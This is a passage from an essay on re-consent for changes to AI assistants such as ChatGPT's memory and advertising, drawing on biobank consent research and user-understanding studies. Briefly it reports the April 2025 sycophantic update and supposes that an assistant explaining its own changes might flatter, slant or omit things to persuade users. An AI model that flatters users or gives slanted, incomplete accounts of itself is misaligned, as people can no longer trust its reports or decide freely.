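In *Medical research with human samples and health data*, Bruns and Winkler nevertheless favor an opt-out system for such research. They compare it with organ donation, where some ethicists would presume consent unless a person has refused. Because research benefits everyone's health, they think it reasonable to expect people who don't want to contribute to say so. They add that strong safeguards and public engagement could help keep such a system ethical. The argument does not extend easily to ChatGPT. Targeted advertising has no comparable public benefit, and better memory mainly helps the user, whom OpenAI can ask.

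Requiring users to accept new terms doesn't ensure that they understand them. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, recalls building a system for a consumer technology company that blocked users until they accepted the latest terms. The system recorded exactly which version each person had accepted and when, so the company could prove that people had agreed, but the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen.

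### Which changes are material

A provider should ask users to consent again only when a change is material. The CTRL team makes a similar distinction with its ethics committee, seeking approval only for amendments that would change the "meaning or intent" of the information or consent. It corrects spelling mistakes without approval.

That works for a consent form, but an assistant can change while its terms stay the same. A test for assistants has to look at the product, and in particular at whether a change brings any of the following:

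- New data: the assistant draws on information it did not use before.
- A new action: it can do something it previously could not.
- A new recipient: someone else receives the user's information.
- A new risk: mistakes could do more harm, or the user loses a safeguard.
- A changed manner: it speaks to the user, or influences them, in a noticeably different way.

Adding advertising might not trigger any of the five tests, since OpenAI says it does not show advertisers users' chats. A new purpose therefore also has to count as a reason to ask for consent again.

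| Change | What was new | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models replace GPT-4o | Manner | Notify users in advance |
| Sycophantic update, April 2025 | Manner and risk, though OpenAI had not recognized the risk | Notify users, and withdraw the update once the problem is known |
| Use of all past conversations, April 2025 | Data | Wait for a yes |
| Ranking of saved memories, October 2025 | Nothing important | Publish |
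| Estimates of users' ages, January 2026 | Purpose | Notify users and let them correct mistakes |
| Advertisements that can draw on memories, February 2026 | Purpose | Wait for a yes |
| Use of connected email for personal answers, May 2026 | Data and purpose | Wait for a yes |
| Automatic memory with a summary, June 2026 | Risk, because the summary may omit things | Let users object, as long as they can keep the old list |
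| Sending email, using websites and running "dots", June to September 2026 | Actions, and often recipients | Wait for a yes, as OpenAI did by having users connect accounts or create dots |

Changes in an assistant's manner are the hardest to judge. A new model may seem like a routine improvement to one person but spoil another's favorite feature. The provider may also misjudge its update, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It should therefore reassess the update after release and tell users if the change is larger than expected.

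A series of small changes can also add up to a material one. Someone who would have accepted each of GPT-4o's major updates might still have disliked their combined effect. To detect this, the provider would have to compare each new version with the one the person last agreed to, instead of the one it replaced.

### Triggers in the Anumati protocol

Kadaboina's Anumati protocol turns some of these ideas into exact rules, but for software agents that use one another's services. The agent offering a service publishes its terms as separate clauses. The agent that wants to use the service must record whether it understands each clause and whether it disputes it. If it disputes a clause, it loses only the functions that clause governs.

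Three events require a new agreement:

1. The service publishes a new version of its terms.
2. The consenting agent's own model, tools or settings change.
3. The agent starts acting for a different person.

A service can choose how sensitive to make the first two triggers. Kadaboina suggests that a financial service might treat either trigger as ending the old consent, while a low-risk service might react only to new terms. Each record identifies the exact version accepted, and any clause whose meaning changes gets a new identifier. An agent can therefore list every change since it last agreed, across any number of versions.

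The protocol does not distinguish important new terms from trivial ones. This is practical because the consenting party is software. In Kadaboina's tests, checking a chain of twenty consent records took less than half a millisecond. A person asked about every new version would soon stop reading. The records show how an agent interpreted the terms, but they are not evidence that the human it acts for agreed to them.

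The second trigger is a change in the party giving consent. Kadaboina includes it because a different model might interpret the same clause differently. People change too, and someone who gladly switched on memory in 2024 might no longer want it on during a divorce, even if ChatGPT had stayed the same. OpenAI could not detect this without prying, but an occasional reminder would let the person reconsider.

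### An illustration with invented numbers

Since people have limited attention, a provider has to weigh the value of each request against its cost. One rule would be to ask again when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that a user would refuse, *H* is the harm of going ahead against that user's wishes, and *C* is the cost of asking. All three can be measured in minutes of the user's time, so that a harm of 60 is one the person would spend an hour to avoid.

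Suppose a request takes half a minute to read and makes the user a little less attentive to later ones. Suppose also that it lowers the chance of reading each of five later important requests properly by two percentage points, and that each unread request does 12 minutes' worth of harm on average. The lost attention then does 5 × 0.02 × 12 = 1.2 minutes' worth of harm. Adding the half minute of reading brings the total burden of asking to 1.7 minutes.

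| Change | Chance of refusal | Harm if refused | Expected harm | Ask again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better ranking of memories | 1% | 5 minutes | 0.05 minutes | No |
| A newer model | 10% | 10 minutes | 1 minute | No |
| Use of all past conversations | 20% | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | Yes |
| Advertisements that draw on memories | 50% | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Yes |

Some people may care much more than the averages suggest. For someone who relies on GPT-4o's manner every day, the harm of losing it might be 100 minutes, and even a 10% chance of refusal would then justify asking. The provider could ask only the people who had chosen that model themselves.

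The estimates would also come from the provider, which usually wants to make the change. OpenAI justified its new default for health records by saying that more than 70% of users had already chosen it, so up to 30% had not. At a 30% chance of refusal, any harm worse than losing about six minutes would justify a request. Asking would also be less of a burden than usual, because users are already making decisions when they connect their records.

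The rule cannot replace permission, so a use outside the original agreement needs users' consent however small the average harm. If 1% of a service's 100 million users would refuse a change, making it anyway affects a million people against their wishes. The rule is therefore most useful for changes that the original agreement arguably covers, where the provider is choosing between notifying users and asking them.

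### When asking becomes routine

The calculation assumes that everyone who would object to a change refuses it when asked. If nine out of ten of those people click "yes" out of habit, asking about past conversations prevents only 1.2 minutes' worth of harm instead of 12, which is less than the burden of asking.

Ploug and Holm (2012), in *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent*, raise this problem for Denmark's national record of patients' medicines. Patients would have the most control if they had to approve every entry in the record and every use of it. But they would then face so many requests that they might start agreeing out of habit, without reflection, which Ploug and Holm call routinisation.

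They compare it with installing software, where four things encourage people to click without thinking. The terms are too long to get through, the requests are frequent, people badly want to use the program, and they expect the terms to be reasonable. Much the same is true of someone who opens ChatGPT to finish a task and sees an update notice.

Ploug and Holm's later article, *Informed consent and routinisation* (2013), distinguishes routinisation from "consent fatigue", a term used in writing on biobanks for when people who get too many requests stop agreeing. Routinisation makes people more likely to agree, so a provider could see a very high acceptance rate when the answers are least informative. The habit can also spread between different kinds of request, so that someone used to accepting new models accepts the use of their email in the same way. A survey by Ploug and Holm of 1,372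 Danish internet users found that people read updates to terms less often than the original terms, though some may not have known about the updates.

Ploug and Holm value consent because it gives people an occasion to reflect, and too many requests can take that occasion away. They do not conclude from this that autonomy is unimportant. They later proposed meta consent, which they describe as only one possible strategy against the problem of too many requests.

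Kaye and colleagues reply that dynamic consent does not require constant requests. A participant can give broad consent, choose to receive no updates, or take a break during an illness and return later. This answers the complaint about frequency if people set their preferences with some care.

Ploug and Holm accept that some people skip the terms because they have had good experience with a provider or judge that little could go wrong. This is sensible for minor updates but less reliable after a material change. For example, someone who has received useful birthday-card suggestions for two years still knows very little about how OpenAI will choose advertisements.

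If a user agrees to a clear and honest request out of habit, a waiver theorist might accept that as consent, but an authorisation theorist would not. A provider could satisfy both more often by making requests about material changes rare and visibly different from ordinary notices. It could also leave the new feature off if the user closed the request without answering, so that inattention at least wouldn't count as agreement.

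### Bruns and Winkler's objection

Bruns and Winkler object to dynamic consent even when people answer carefully. They use the term more narrowly than Kaye and colleagues do, to mean a system that asks donors to approve each study. They agree that online tools can help a biobank keep in touch with donors who have given broad consent, but warn that the tools could become "informational dumping grounds" where donors struggle to find what matters.

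Bruns and Winkler's more original argument, about control, is that respecting autonomy does not require researchers to act on whatever someone happens to choose. Following O'Neill, they hold that an autonomous choice involves reflection. They imagine Melvin, who lets one genetic study use his data and refuses another. He may have acted on a whim, pressed "Reject" by accident, or been unconsciously biased against the woman leading the second study. Dynamic consent would treat his refusal as a decision to respect in every case.

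They also doubt that most of the extra choices would be worth having, because many studies on a platform would differ only in minor details. Some donors would have good reasons to choose, such as wanting to support neglected research on women's health. But those donors want medical research as a whole to change direction, and a decision about one person's sample cannot achieve that.

Accidents are the easiest part of Melvin's case to deal with, since a system can ask people to confirm their answers, as CTRL does. His whims and biases are harder, but consent protects poor choices in other settings. If a patient refuses an operation because he dislikes the surgeon's accent, the surgeon still may not operate. Bruns and Winkler acknowledge that O'Neill's point raises a problem for informed consent in general. On the waiver account, the norms protecting Melvin's data hold until he waives them,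 and he needs no good reason to leave them in place.

The public value of research might sometimes outweigh a refusal made on a whim. But a user who won't let ChatGPT use conversations about a divorce takes little away from anyone else, so there is less reason to examine their motives.

Bruns and Winkler's argument is a good reason not to ask users to consent to each update. But they still expect researchers to ask again about uses outside the original consent, so their argument doesn't justify OpenAI skipping the requests that matter most.

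### Letting AI explain the change or answer for the user

AI might help people who can't keep up with the requests. Under a proposal called "demonstrated consent", donors could ask a language model how researchers had used their samples. A blockchain, a digital record designed to resist later alteration, would store the history. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) compares the idea to an app for chatting with your samples. Donors could learn as much as they wanted without constantly managing their preferences.

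Alexiou and colleagues worry that the model would sometimes invent facts, and that donors who could see the record only through the model could not check them. They also question how it would judge whether someone had understood, which dynamic consent systems often test with a short quiz. They suggest making the model optional and letting donors inspect the record directly. Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Consent, Legal Certainty and the Need for Governance*, add that if the model adapts its explanation to each donor, donors receive different information even though they are supposed to be agreeing to the same thing.

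An assistant could explain its own changes clearly. Before ChatGPT began drawing on old conversations, for example, it could have shown users two answers to the same question, one that used those conversations and one that didn't. But the company that wants the change also trained the assistant, so the explanation could be slanted even if nobody intended it. A person who asked ChatGPT in late April 2025 whether to accept its expanded memory might have been consulting a model that tended to flatter and agree. An assistant that remembers its user could also emphasize the benefits most likely to persuade them.

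Users also can't assume that an assistant's account of itself is complete. OpenAI warns that the sources ChatGPT lists under a personalized answer may not show everything that shaped the answer. A provider could reduce these problems by giving everyone the same short written description, having someone outside the company check it, and letting the assistant answer questions about it. Users could then ask another company's assistant for a second opinion on the description.

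Other researchers want AI to make some of the decisions. An agent may need many pieces of information to finish one task, and stopping to ask about each would defeat the point of using it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data they would let an agent share in various situations. They built a system to predict such decisions from a person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% counting only its most confident predictions. Without any earlier answers from the person, it was right 66.9% of the time.

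Even at 85.1% accuracy, about one prediction in seven is wrong, and users may be unable to take back information an agent shares by mistake. A correct prediction is also only presumed consent, unless the person has authorised the system to decide. People's choices about material changes are especially hard to predict, because these changes raise questions they haven't answered before. Years of decisions about sharing an address with restaurants, for example, would be little help in predicting whether someone wants their memories to influence advertisements.

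People can knowingly delegate some decisions. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that under European law an agent has no will of its own, and its acceptance generally binds the user only within the authority the user gave it. That authority could be precise, such as permission to spend up to €100. Rida adds that a faulty recommendation or a pushy interface can undermine the user's consent, so a recorded authorisation does not prove that the user chose freely.

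A user might reasonably let an assistant accept a restaurant's booking terms, but letting it accept changes to its own memory, powers or uses of data is riskier. Wu and colleagues assume that the assistant is trustworthy and that the main threat comes from outside tools, but here the request comes from the assistant's own provider. Any authority to consent on the user's behalf should therefore exclude changes to the assistant itself. Under that rule, ChatGPT could have explained the new advertisements to the person in the running example in February 2026, but only that person could have agreed to them.

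## What people understand when they agree

Asking users for consent again protects them only if they understand what the provider is asking. Philosophers agree that consent requires some understanding, but they disagree about how much. Most of the evidence about what people understand comes from medical research, and how troubling it is depends on how much understanding consent requires.

### How much a person has to understand

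The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual view that consent is informed if the person "understands fully all that has been disclosed". Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, call this the standard view and find it in all the major codes of research ethics. One set of guidelines lists 26 things that researchers must tell participants, and makes researchers responsible for ensuring that participants adequately understand them. Adequate understanding need not be complete, so a participant might only have to know roughly how likely and serious the main risks are.

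Many people in real trials know less than this. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in which 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had already been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If the standard view is right, these patients did not validly consent. Researchers should then stop such trials until they can test everyone's understanding, but few researchers or ethicists have reacted that way.

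Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, thinks the standard view mistakes an aspiration for a minimum requirement. Researchers should try to make themselves understood, but consent can be valid even if they fail. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, explains the reasoning behind this. One purpose of understanding is to let people protect their interests. If an independent committee has approved a trial, and the trial is good for a patient even without counting its benefits to others, her interests are safe whether or not she understands it. Her ignorance is therefore no reason to reject her consent.

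Bromwich replies that very few trials are like this. Even a trial comparing two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies, which carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. If a trial adds no such procedures, patients who think their treatment is meant for their own good are correct, so they have no misconception to excuse. She also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that we treat ignorant consent to a beneficial trial like ignorant refusal. Someone who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has done anything to her without her permission.

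A provider might use Sreenivasan's argument to say that users need not understand an update that is good for them. OpenAI could point to its own evaluations of the 2026 memory system. But no independent committee had judged the system to be in users' interests, and the argument would not cover advertisements, which mainly benefit the company.

Bromwich keeps Sreenivasan's distinction between disclosing a fact and getting someone to understand it. Millum and Bromwich build on this by giving disclosure and understanding different purposes. Researchers must disclose relevant facts because withholding them is a way of controlling someone's decision. The person consenting has to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. This list comes from their earlier paper, *Understanding, Communication,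 and Consent*.

They support the distinction with two imaginary cases. In the first, a researcher knows of two risks from a drug, discloses both, and adds that there may be others nobody knows about. There are in fact two more, but the participant's consent still seems valid. In the second, the researcher also knows about a third risk and doesn't mention it. The consent now seems invalid, although the participant's understanding is the same, so the difference must lie in what the researcher did.

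Before the sycophantic update, OpenAI was like the honest researcher in that it had not recognized the problem, though the researcher also warned people about unknown risks. A company that asked people to switch memory on without saying it already planned to use their memories for advertising would be like the researcher who kept quiet.

ChatGPT's expansion of memory in April 2025 does badly even by this lenient standard. Someone who pressed "Not now" on the notice could reasonably have thought they were dismissing an announcement, and might not have known that OpenAI would treat them as having agreed.

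It is harder to say how much detail people need about what they are consenting to. Is it enough to know that ChatGPT "remembers things", or must they also know that it draws on every old conversation? Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), in *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"*, met the same difficulty with biobanks. They had asked a panel of experts to agree on the facts a donor must understand for consent to be valid, and then showed the panel that many American adults would fail to understand them. Millum and Bromwich report that about a third of potential donors still missed something when retested after reviewing the material. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who did not understand them, and many panelists could not reconcile this unwillingness with their own views on consent.

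### What biobank donors knew

*To share or not to share* (McGuire et al., 2011) reports on the 323 adults in the Baylor trial of three consent forms, which offered different choices about sharing genomic data. *Participants' recall and understanding of genomic research and large-scale data sharing* (Robinson et al., 2013) describes follow-up interviews with 229 participants. More than a quarter did not remember signing a consent form. When asked who they had allowed to receive their data, 54% could not answer correctly.

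*Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* (Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire, 2014) describes the 54% differently, as including both people who could not at first recall with whom they had agreed to share their data and people who did not understand that "open access" meant anyone on the internet could use it. Those who forgot may have understood the decision when they made it, but those who never realized that strangers could download their genome did not know what they were permitting, and so would fail even Millum and Bromwich's test. Because the 54% combines the two groups, it doesn't show how many people gave invalid consent.

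Robinson and colleagues also found that poor recall did not affect people's final decisions about sharing. But in another project, the Texas Cancer Research Biobank, a fuller explanation seems to have changed many people's minds. Pereira and colleagues report that staff met with 37 patients who had agreed to open access, explained the alternatives and answered their questions. Afterwards, 14 (38%) withdrew that permission. These patients may have first agreed to something they would have refused if they had understood it. However, the biobank had no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds just because someone asked again.

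Even after the session, only 73% of the patients showed adequate understanding, which meant knowing that they had agreed to open access, who could see the data, and that sharing it carried a risk of discrimination. The biobank would release data only from people who met this standard. The Personal Genome Project, which also publishes volunteers' data, requires them to answer every question in an entrance exam correctly, though they may retake it. An assistant's provider could ask two or three such questions before using what the assistant has stored about someone to choose advertisements.

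Donors may also misunderstand the protections meant to make a long-lasting agreement acceptable. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* summarizes a Swedish survey of 930 donors by Hoeyer and colleagues. Although 64.5% knew they had consented to donate blood, only 31.6% believed they could withdraw. Defenders of broad consent rely on the right to withdraw as a safeguard, but it does little for donors who are unaware of it.

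Some biobanks have done much better. The same review describes an Italian project that gave 430 cancer patients information from several sources. More than 95% knew they were taking part in a biobank, and they answered more than 95% of test questions correctly. In an American study of 200 patients, voluntariness was among the best-understood topics, while confidentiality and potential risks were among the worst understood. People may therefore know that they can refuse to take part without knowing much about what taking part involves.

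*Secondary use of genomic data* reports on about a thousand patients who received counseling before genomic testing. Roughly nine in ten knew that researchers could share their data in anonymized form. Only 1% misremembered their decision about sharing identifiable data, and another 6% could not recall it. The patients who were wrong or unsure took a median of 62 days to answer the survey, compared with 29 for the others, which suggests that some had forgotten.

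*Participant recall and understandings of information on biobanking and future genomic research* (Luthuli, Ngwenya and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews at a South African biobank that used broad consent. The researchers interviewed 24 participants about seven months after they joined, along with staff and people who had declined. Some participants remembered basic facts about the genetic research. Others thought the blood was only for health screening, or said nobody had explained the samples at all. Staff had explained the project to groups of ten to twenty people and allowed 15 to 30 minutes for reading, questions and reflection. One staff member thought some young people were interested only in the grocery voucher they received for taking part.

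Luthuli and colleagues blame both the amount of information and participants' lack of interest in genetics. Users of an assistant may be similarly uninterested in how its memory works, especially if the explanation interrupts a task.

### Better forms and the feeling of being informed

If people misunderstand because consent forms are long and badly written, better forms should help. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 334 American adults, who imagined they were patients considering a stroke-prevention trial. One group read the 21-page form from the real trial, another read a 14-page version with tables, timelines and simpler language, and a third read a three-page summary. They then answered 14 questions without being able to look back.

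| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7,080 words | 3,941 words | 1,376 words |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Identified the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Answered the question on random assignment correctly | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form did best overall, and the short form did not score significantly better than the long one. Cutting a form can remove explanations that people need, so a brief pop-up about a new memory feature may be easy to read but still leave users confused.

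People in every group felt almost equally well informed. Among readers of the long form, 93% felt well informed but only 31% could identify the most common risk, so at least six in ten felt well informed without being able to identify that risk. A provider will learn little about what users understand by asking whether they feel informed.

Results for simpler forms have been less encouraging in real trials. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, studied 4,229 people joining START, an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment. Clinics used either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821 words. When asked how researchers would assign people to treatment groups, 82.0% of those with the standard form and 80.2% of those with the concise form correctly chose a random method. Both groups had a median score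 of 13 out of 16.

Two differences between the trials could explain this. START participants could talk to clinic staff, who may have corrected misunderstandings whichever form people had read. Participants in Emanuel and colleagues' trial had no staff to ask, which makes their situation closer to that of someone reading a notice in ChatGPT. Emanuel and colleagues also lowered the reading level by almost five school grades, while the concise START form was only about one grade easier to read than the standard one.

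Other differences were larger in START. About 73% of participants who had not finished high school answered the question about random assignment correctly, compared with 93% of those with postgraduate education. People also did better at clinics that always sent the consent form before the visit, though those clinics may have differed in other ways. A provider could likewise announce a material change a week before asking for a decision, instead of doing both in the same pop-up.

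*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve understanding, all from randomized trials. Longer discussions significantly improved it in three of the six attempts that used them. Improved forms did so in 41% of attempts, and videos and other multimedia in 31%. Among the 22 attempts whose results could be pooled, forms had the largest average effect. That average may be misleading, because the trials varied greatly and many of the forms raised scores by only a few percentage points.

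In other studies, too, participants felt informed, but some did not remember basic facts. *Developing a digital informed consent app* describes parents in Amsterdam who joined a study of children's health. Most felt that the app had told them enough to decide, but nearly a quarter did not recall that they would receive questionnaires. *Determinants of willingness to share personal genomic data* cites a study whose participants felt well informed and confident, although 14% did not know that a US government database held their anonymized data.

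People may feel informed enough because they trust the institution to handle the details. In an online trial about alcohol use, described in *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall*, more than a third of respondents did not remember reading about how researchers would analyze the data and publish the results. One participant called the question irrelevant and wrote, "I am expecting that you follow research ethics." Such trust can be reasonable when an ethics committee has approved the study. Someone who trusts a technology company in the same way may be assuming that a similar committee exists.

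### Why the tests cannot cover unknown uses

All of these tests need an answer key. Nishimura and colleagues define understanding as a participant's grasp of the information given during the consent process. Emanuel and colleagues could mark their participants' answers because the trial's procedures and known risks were already settled. Nobody in 2024 could have marked a ChatGPT user's answer about how the memory summary of 2026 would work. A perfect score on a quiz about the original feature would show that the person understood the list of notes, but it would not measure their grasp of the later system.

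More detailed forms do not solve this problem. *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking* tested a two-page form on 56 diabetes patients, who could also open extra information taken from a much longer form. When asked to mark any additional sentences that would matter to their decision, 34 marked none. This suggests that two pages were enough for many people. But the patients could only choose from sentences already written, so the test could not identify any future use the forms left out that would have mattered to them.

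Researchers can still test whether people know that something is uncertain. The concise START form included a warning about possible unknown risks and a promise to tell participants about any that researchers discovered. Researchers could ask participants whether they had noticed both. With broad consent, they could ask donors which kinds of research the biobank excludes, who approves new studies and how to leave. These questions already have answers when the donor signs. The Swedish question about withdrawal was one of them, and most donors got it wrong.

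Another response is to stop making valid consent depend on how much the person understands. *Advance research directives* discusses this option for patients who agree now to research that may take place after they lose the capacity to decide. On this view, consent is an act of communication that changes what other people may do, much as it is on the waiver account. This could allow consent to a future study that nobody can fully describe. But the two sides must still have roughly the same permission in mind, and people's ideas about AI memory suggest that they often don't.

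### How users picture an assistant's memory

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought AI memory worked, using ChatGPT as the main example. The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly university-educated. Their answers fell into four groups. The table compares these beliefs with how ChatGPT works and lists mistakes they might lead to.

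| What the user believes | How this compares with ChatGPT | A mistake it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lasts only within one conversation | Wrong if memory is on | Opening a new chat to keep a private subject separate |
| Memory adds conversations to the model's training data | Confuses memory with training, which has its own setting | Turning memory off and assuming this stops training |
| The assistant selects or summarizes what to remember | Roughly right | Assuming that the visible summary contains everything |
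| The user has no clear idea | Not applicable | Missing the importance of a notice about memory |

The belief that memory ends with the conversation would undermine consent most directly. One participant thought that memory could last only within "the same dialogue window". Someone who believes this and leaves memory on does not know what they are permitting, even by Millum and Bromwich's standard. Some participants started new chats to clear an instruction that had disrupted the assistant's responses. Since April 2025, ChatGPT may draw on old chats in new ones, so someone who mentioned their divorce in an earlier chat may not be able to keep it out of a later conversation by starting a new one.

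People who confuse memory with training may worry too much about one setting and too little about the other. They might refuse useful birthday reminders because they think the information will become part of a public model, yet leave the training setting on. A better explanation could lead them to accept more as well as refuse more.

The participants who thought the assistant picked out important points came closest to OpenAI's description. One of them imagined it extracting what it needed and storing it in a separate "memory", which fairly describes the 2024 list. But by June 2026 that understanding would have been outdated for some users, because ChatGPT could draw on material that the new summary left out.

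In a study by Zhang and colleagues, technical knowledge did not guarantee that participants understood the assistant's memory function. One participant, an AI researcher, had never used it, and another wasn't sure it existed. Participants of all backgrounds, including frequent AI users, showed this sort of uncertainty.

A study of 18 young people cannot show how common each belief is. The participants also used several assistants, so some of their beliefs may have been true of another product. And if someone had never switched on ChatGPT's memory, a mistake about it does not show that their consent was invalid. The interviews are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes users make than of how many users have agreed to something they misunderstand.

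Evidence about online terms suggests that many users will not correct these mistakes by reading. SoundRocket, a survey company, recounts a 2018 experiment in which 98% of students joining a fictitious social network accepted terms that required them to give up their first-born child. Similarly, people spent a median of less than four seconds on Kadaboina's update screen. But the experiment shows only that people skip terms, and they can learn about a product in other ways.

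Users of an assistant can learn how it works by using it, an advantage over biobank donors, who never see what happens to their samples in the laboratory. Someone who sees "Memory updated" after mentioning a toddler, and later gets a suggestion for the child's birthday card, has seen how the feature works. But experience teaches people only about effects they can notice. If a memory influences which advertisement appears, the user may have no way to tell.

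### Which forms of consent the evidence damages

The findings pose the greatest problem for the standard view combined with the authorisation account. Its defenders can reply that the people who failed these tests gave invalid consent, and that the common practice of accepting it may be wrong. But nearly one in five START participants did not know how researchers would assign their treatment, even after contact with clinic staff. Anyone who requires understanding of every important fact would have to turn many such people away or find a much better way to explain those facts.

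Broad consent doesn't require donors to understand each future study, so their ignorance of particular studies is not a strong objection to it. The Swedish result is a stronger objection, because donors who don't know they can withdraw are missing a fact that was available from the start and that would protect them from uses they dislike. The yearly reports that Mikkelsen and colleagues propose could help by repeating how to withdraw, though they would help less if donors ignored them.

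People have to understand more under tiered consent, because they need to know how the options differ. Many participants in the Baylor trial did not know who they had agreed to share their data with. A user who thinks memory is a form of training could make similar mistakes with an assistant's five tiers, and the provider would then follow those choices exactly. Menus need examples of what each choice would allow, such as "ChatGPT may mention your divorce when you ask about holidays."

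Ongoing re-consent deals better with forgetting because the provider asks just before the change. The new use also exists by then, so the provider can describe it and test whether people have understood. But repeating a confusing question will not make it clearer, and the START results suggest that shortening it may not either.

The waiver account and Millum and Bromwich's view fit these results best because they require less understanding. But neither can excuse a provider whose users do not realize that they are agreeing to anything. The results do not support the argument from ignorance, which concerns facts that nobody could have disclosed. They give more support to Solove's complaint that people cannot manage the facts already available to them.

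### A study of assistant users

Better evidence would come from people who already use an assistant's memory and are about to receive a real change to it. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand of them to the provider's usual notice, a clearer notice with "yes" and "no" buttons, or the clearer notice followed by a short conversation with a person. They would test everyone's understanding immediately and again three months later. Participants should be allowed to check their settings during the test, because someone who can find the right answer doesn't need to memorize it.

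The questions could follow Millum and Bromwich's three requirements by asking users whether they agreed to something, how they would refuse it now, and whether the assistant may use a conversation from last year and for what purposes. Researchers could also describe ten possible future changes and ask users which ones their agreement would allow. The provider would have to write down its own answers before the study. If users and the provider disagreed about most of the ten, they would not share an understanding of the permission, even though nobody yet knew which changes would happen.

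After the second test, everyone would choose their settings again, but only half of each group would first receive a full explanation. This would correct the weakness in the Texas project by separating the effect of understanding from the effect of being asked twice. If both halves made similar choices, misunderstandings would matter less to users' decisions than critics fear. If many more of the people who received the explanation refused, providers could no longer treat the original agreements as good evidence of what informed users would accept.

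## What people do when given more choices or asked again and again

People who understand a consent request may still not want many such requests. Surveys have asked people how much say they want over later uses of their data. Fewer studies have recorded what people do when they have that say, and the results often differ from what the surveys suggest.

### What people say they want

Kaufman, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of U.S Adults’ Opinions*, asked 2,601 Americans about a planned national study of genes and health. Each person read one of eight randomly assigned descriptions of how the study would ask for consent, then said whether they would share samples and data on those terms. Of those who read about broad consent, 64% said they would share, compared with 72% for a request before each study, 73% for dynamic consent and 75% for a menu of choices.

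Four of the eight descriptions also promised a website where participants could see which studies were using their information and what each had learned. People who read that promise were almost equally willing to share under all four forms of consent. People may therefore have disliked broad consent partly because they couldn't see how their data was being used. A provider could fix that by showing users what it does with their memories, without asking them to make more decisions.

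Howe, Chadwick and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, surveyed 1,684 British people, most of them members of two long-running health studies. In the survey, 39.0% wanted researchers to ask once, on the original consent form, while 41.7% wanted a request each time, with the option to refuse. On another question, 60.1% wanted to consent separately for each type of organization. Howe and colleagues nevertheless advise against re-consent, which they consider intrusive for participants and too much work for researchers. Their figures need some caution, because only 16.4% of the people they invited replied, and the survey ended in July 2020.

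The options on a questionnaire affect the result too. *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks* describes a national survey that let people answer that their preference would depend on the project, and 29.4% did. Another 39.0% wanted a request for every project, and only 17.7% wanted a single request. Many people may want to hear only about the uses they would object to.

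Kaufman and colleagues warn that what people say about an imaginary study will not match what they do. Three in ten of their respondents changed their answer about joining between the start and end of a 20-minute survey, half becoming more willing and half less. *The Public’s Awareness of and Attitude Toward Research Biobanks* cites a review covering six countries, in which 40% to 96% of people said they would join a biobank and 10% to 98% did. Surveys can also underestimate willingness, since *Public’s attitudes on participation in a biobank for research* notes that real willingness may be higher than hypothetical willingness. A provider therefore can't use such surveys to work out how many users would refuse a change.

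### Real choices in an Australian study

*Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) draws on real decisions recorded in Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian project that offered couples a test for their chance of having a child with a severe inherited condition. Couples enrolled online, mostly through an adapted version of the CTRL system. They could answer ten optional questions about later research, choosing "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each. People who skipped the questions had given broad consent on another page.

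Of 18,212 people, 23.5% made at least one detailed choice. This proportion depended heavily on how people came across the questions, so it doesn't show that the other three quarters preferred broad consent.

| How people reached the questions | Number of people | Made at least one choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optional page in the portal | 17,950 | 22.6% |
| Optional page in the portal, in couples who had contacted staff about data or samples | 44 | 43.2% |
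| A step in the enrolment forms | 86 | 87.2% |
| A step in the enrolment forms, with staff present | 132 | 100% |

Portal users had to open the page from a dashboard, where it was listed below the link to their test results. Of the 13,913 who made no choice, 91.3% never opened the page, so they can't be said to have preferred broad consent to the detailed questions. Many may not have known what the page contained. The other 1,216 opened it and left without choosing, which is slightly better evidence that they didn't mind, though they could also have been confused or short of time.

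Nearly everyone who saw the questions during enrolment answered, even though the questions were marked as optional. This was not a controlled experiment. The group of 86 had usually switched to the other forms because of a technical problem, and people often fill in whatever is in front of them. But technical problems are unlikely to explain the difference between 23% and 87%, which Haas and colleagues attribute to the position of the page.

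About 78% of the choosers allowed universities and non-profit organizations to use their data, 59.2% allowed governments, and 33.7% allowed commercial organizations. Most (57.5%) wanted to be notified every time someone shared their information.

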